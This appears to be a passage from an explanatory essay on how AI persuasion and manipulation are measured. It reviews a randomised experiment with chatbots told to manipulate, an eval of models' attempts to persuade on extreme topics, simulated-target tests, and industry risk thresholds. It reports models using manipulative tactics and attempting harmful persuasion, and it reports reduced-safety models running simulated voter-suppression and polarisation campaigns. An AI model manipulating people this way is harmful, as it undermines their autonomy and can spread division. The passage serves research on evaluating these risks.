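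The advice is sound, but the experiment doesn't rule out that manipulative tactics have an effect large enough to matter. Of the people who talked to the version told to manipulate, 40.3% agreed to sign a petition, compared with 38.8% for the version given only the goal. The rough 95% interval for the difference is −2.4 to 5.5 percentage points. The goal-only version beat the cards by only 5.2 points, so adding the tactics could have doubled that gain without the study detecting it.

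The instruction to manipulate did increase the share of people whose existing belief grew stronger in finance and health. In health, it also increased the share who changed sides, from 41% to 55%. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, because they had tested the judge only on that subject. They therefore don't know how many tactics the model used in finance and health, where the instruction had its clearest effects.

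People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it vilified a group or gave them reasons to distrust the people and institutions around them. We can't tell from these correlations which tactics work, because a model may appeal to fear in response to someone who is already resisting. The researchers also didn't adjust these results for the number of correlations they tested. Randomly assigning individual tactics would be a better test.

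### Twelve measures, several verdicts

Each subject had two belief measures and two behaviour measures. A participant who began on the opposite side from the model or cards counted as changed if their rating crossed the midpoint of 50. A participant who began neutral or in agreement counted only if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone could therefore count as changed after moving from 49 to 51 but not after moving from 5 to 45.

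The percentages below come from the published counts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Existing belief strengthened | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Changed sides | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| Donated from a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
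| **Finance** | | | |
| Existing preference strengthened | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Changed preferred fund | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Asked to see a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested an extra bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| **Health** | | | |
| Existing preference strengthened | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Asked to see a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
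| Gave up bonus money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

A company that measured only money would find an effect in finance but not in policy or health, while measuring only commitments in principle would show an effect in policy but not in finance. In health, the AI affected beliefs but not behaviour. One of those changes in belief was the opposite of the intended effect, as people whose preference the goal-only version supported were less likely to strengthen it than people who read the cards.

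The study's failure to find an effect on policy donations is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Both AI groups donated more often than the control group, but the researchers compared each with the control group separately. Combining the two AI groups gives a difference of about 2.6 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.035 before any correction for multiple tests. This doesn't prove that the AI affected donations, but it makes the study a poor basis for concluding that there was no effect.

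The petition result depends partly on the belief result. Participants saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and a signature counted only if it also matched the side the model or cards had argued for. Anything that brought more people onto that side would therefore raise the count. Assuming that people who began neutral or on the favoured side ended up on that side, about 49% of those on it signed in the control group and 52% in the group whose AI had instructions to manipulate. More than half of the apparent effect on signing would then come from people changing sides. In the petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, everyone assigned to a petition could sign it whatever they believed.

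### The cards and the invented stakes

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the share of people who experience it divided by the share who don't. In the policy experiment, the odds of changing sides were 2.1 times as high with the AI told to manipulate as with the cards, but the share of people who changed sides was only about 1.6 times as high. Readers can easily mistake the first number for the second.

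An odds ratio also depends on how persuasive the control group's cards were. After conversations with the version told to manipulate, more people strengthened their preference in health (59%) than in finance (49%). But the odds ratio for strengthened beliefs was only 1.04 in health, compared with 4.8 in finance, because the control groups differed much more, at 58% in health and 17% in finance. If the health cards had been as weak as the finance cards, the same health conversations would have had an odds ratio of about 7.

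The health cards were written as reviews by other users, which may be more persuasive than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. The chatbot may also have been worse at discussing health. Participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive on that subject, and the researchers suspect its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that people are harder to manipulate about their health than about their money.

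The stakes were also invented. The charities, investment funds and supplements didn't exist, and no one ran the market simulation that was supposed to determine what happened to the invested bonus. Participants couldn't leave the browser window to look anything up. The choices of those who believed the story are still evidence of what they would do with a few dollars, but anyone who suspected it was fake had less reason to take the choice seriously.

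Even a choice the participant believed in wasn't necessarily bad. The model argued for the safer fund in some conversations and the riskier one in others, so a person who took good advice would count as a success for the AI.

Results also varied by country, with India differing from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Participants in India were more willing to commit themselves on policy and health, but fewer had strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons combine the AI groups with the control group, so they show how readily people in each country took part in the tasks, not how much more the AI affected them.

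### Counting attempts

Some topics, such as terrorist recruitment, are too dangerous for any experiment with human targets. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures whether a model will attempt such persuasion, not whether it succeeds.

Their Attempt to Persuade Eval covers 600 statements, from harmless opinions to calls for murder and child abuse. One model is told to persuade a user of a statement, a second plays a user who rejects it, and a third reads each message and decides whether it was an attempt to persuade. An attempt is any content apparently intended to shape someone's beliefs or actions, whether or not it succeeds. Honest arguments count as much as manipulative ones, so a model that calmly argued for a harmless opinion would score 100% here and zero on the Google tactics test.

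Kowal and colleagues argue that a failed attempt still matters, since an argument that leaves one person unmoved may work on someone more vulnerable. Attempts also fit into the chain from message to harm:

**people persuaded = requests × share of requests attempted × people reached per attempt × share persuaded**

If a model almost never tries to persuade people on a topic, how persuasive it can be hardly matters there. But a high attempt rate doesn't show how many people would be convinced.

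The test can reveal harmful behavior in a model that a company would call safe if it measured only refusals of direct requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused all 100 direct requests for help with harmful acts, but tried to persuade someone else to commit the same kinds of acts 59 times out of 100.

Attempt rates changed considerably over the following months. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts on the clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, compared with about 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

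The setting mattered nearly as much as the model. Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate was about 90% at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high one. With two sentences removed from the instructions, one calling the exercise a research study, the rate was 75%. A single attempt rate therefore means little without the settings and prompt. It also applies only to the model with its safeguards in place. After retraining removed GPT-4o's safeguards, the model attempted 93% to 100% of requests in each harmful category.

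Deciding what counts as an attempt is easier than detecting manipulation, but still not simple. Kowal and colleagues had three researchers label a sample of messages, and the AI judge agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on the harmful topics. The sample excluded outright refusals, which would have been easy to label, and included extra borderline cases. When the judge rated the strength of an attempt on a 100-point scale, it was right about 2% of the time, little better than guessing, which is a good reason to report only whether an attempt took place.

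### When the target is also a model

Two earlier OpenAI tests measured whether attempts succeeded, but against a simulated target. In MakeMePay, one model tried to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay it tried to get the other to say a particular word. A payment in MakeMePay shows only how one program responds to another. It isn't a late outcome close to financial loss, because the model that pays has nothing to lose.

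Simulated targets are cheap, and researchers can expose them to content that would be unethical to show to people. Whether they respond as people do is much less certain. Akbulut and colleagues ran their policy task with simulated participants as well as real ones, and the same judge counted the tactics:

| Model's instructions | Replies with a tactic, real participants | Replies with a tactic, simulated participants |
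|---|---|---|
| Pursue a hidden goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Pursue it and manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |

The simulation put the two versions in the right order but more than doubled both rates. Akbulut and colleagues think the rates were higher because simulated people behave differently in conversation. They had instructed some of these simulated people to resist and challenge the model, which might provoke more pressure from it. They also note that researchers can prompt the model more aggressively in a simulation than they could with real people, so the use of simulated people may not explain the whole gap.

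The choice of simulated target affects the attempt test too. When Kowal and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of GPT-4o to play the user, GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful topics rose from 64% to 71%, and its refusals fell from 28% to 19%. GPT-4o often complied in both cases, but a company with a 70% limit on attempts would have passed it with GPT-4o as the target and failed it with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

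Both comparisons concern what the persuading model did. Neither shows whether simulated people change their minds as often as real people, and a test like MakeMePay would need evidence that they do. Researchers could check this by running many models against both simulated and real people and applying the trial-level check for surrogates described earlier.

### What the rules and policies count

According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulation that works below the level of awareness or takes advantage of people's vulnerabilities, but only if significant harm results or is likely to. They say the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A model that shamed thousands of users without changing anyone's decision would do badly on the Google tactics test, but might not fall under the ban or meet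 the Code's definition.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it tracks (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory in March 2026.

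In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its thresholds for severe risks. It said it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Anthropic has two tiers. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over a long period without the target noticing.

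| Rule or policy | What has to be true | Closest measure described here |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Significant harm happens or is likely | Small choices in experiments designed to avoid harm |
| EU Code of Practice | Mainly a harmful outcome | Company tests of influence or capability |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Misuse could change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes contexts | Odds of belief change and small commitments, compared with cards |
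| Anthropic's Tier 2 | Near-autonomous campaigns and lasting, unnoticed belief change | Score for a campaign aimed at simulated users |
| OpenAI since April 2025 | No persuasion threshold | Whether replies break its policies, and misuse found after release |

Google's experiments come closest to matching their threshold, because they use real people and measure both beliefs and behaviour. But the published definition does not quantify "substantially". In finance, the AI told to manipulate raised the share of people changing funds from 35% to 65%, which most people would call substantial, although the funds were fictional and the money hypothetical.

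Comparing a new model with an old one doesn't show whether the new one has crossed a safety threshold either. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found more manipulative behaviour than in earlier models but no evidence of greater efficacy. They note that the odds of belief change had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the error bars were too wide for the difference to be significant. They think the most likely explanation is that the newer model was more effective. A doubling is the best single estimate, but the data are also consistent with no change. Even a precise finding of no change would leave open whether the new model has crossed the threshold, because the older model might already have crossed it.

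OpenAI relies more on evidence from actual use. Investigations can reveal real campaigns with real audiences, which no laboratory test can do, but they come after the damage, and some campaigns are never detected. Before release, OpenAI measures how the model behaves. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model's responses and actions stay within policy on difficult prompts, and includes a test of emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI chose prompts that its existing models handled badly and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Multiplying those rates by the number of ChatGPT users would greatly overstate the number of bad replies.

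### A threshold that simulation can't settle

The mismatch is clearest in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic told the model to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms. In one scenario it had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other, inflame divisions within a country. The simulation included obstacles such as banned accounts. Anthropic tested a variant with reduced safety training to see what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

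| Model, with reduced safety training | Voter suppression, out of 32 | Polarisation, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Each score is the median of eight attempts at the hardest level. Mythos 5.1's scores fell within the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive. The model scored close to the maximum, so the test could no longer separate models near the threshold. Claude also simulated the targets, and Anthropic says success against them doesn't necessarily carry over to real people. The fully trained versions refused both tasks.

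Anthropic is right that these scores can't establish lasting belief change. They measure how well a model runs a campaign, and an expertly run campaign may persuade nobody, as several of the real influence operations in the previous section suggest. But the same argument would apply to any score on this test. In July 2026 Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be well below the ability to run such an operation autonomously, so the simulation could help show that a model is below the safety threshold. If a high score is always inconclusive, though, the simulation can never show that a model has reached the threshold.

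The simulation tested whether the model could run the campaign, but part of Tier 2 depends on human targets. A study like the eight-week hidden-persuasion experiment or the WhatsApp experiment could test that part in a new model. It would take weeks, and a company would have to decide how to treat the model until the results came in. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with Tier 2 unresolved, and said it was strengthening its safeguards and developing a more realistic test.
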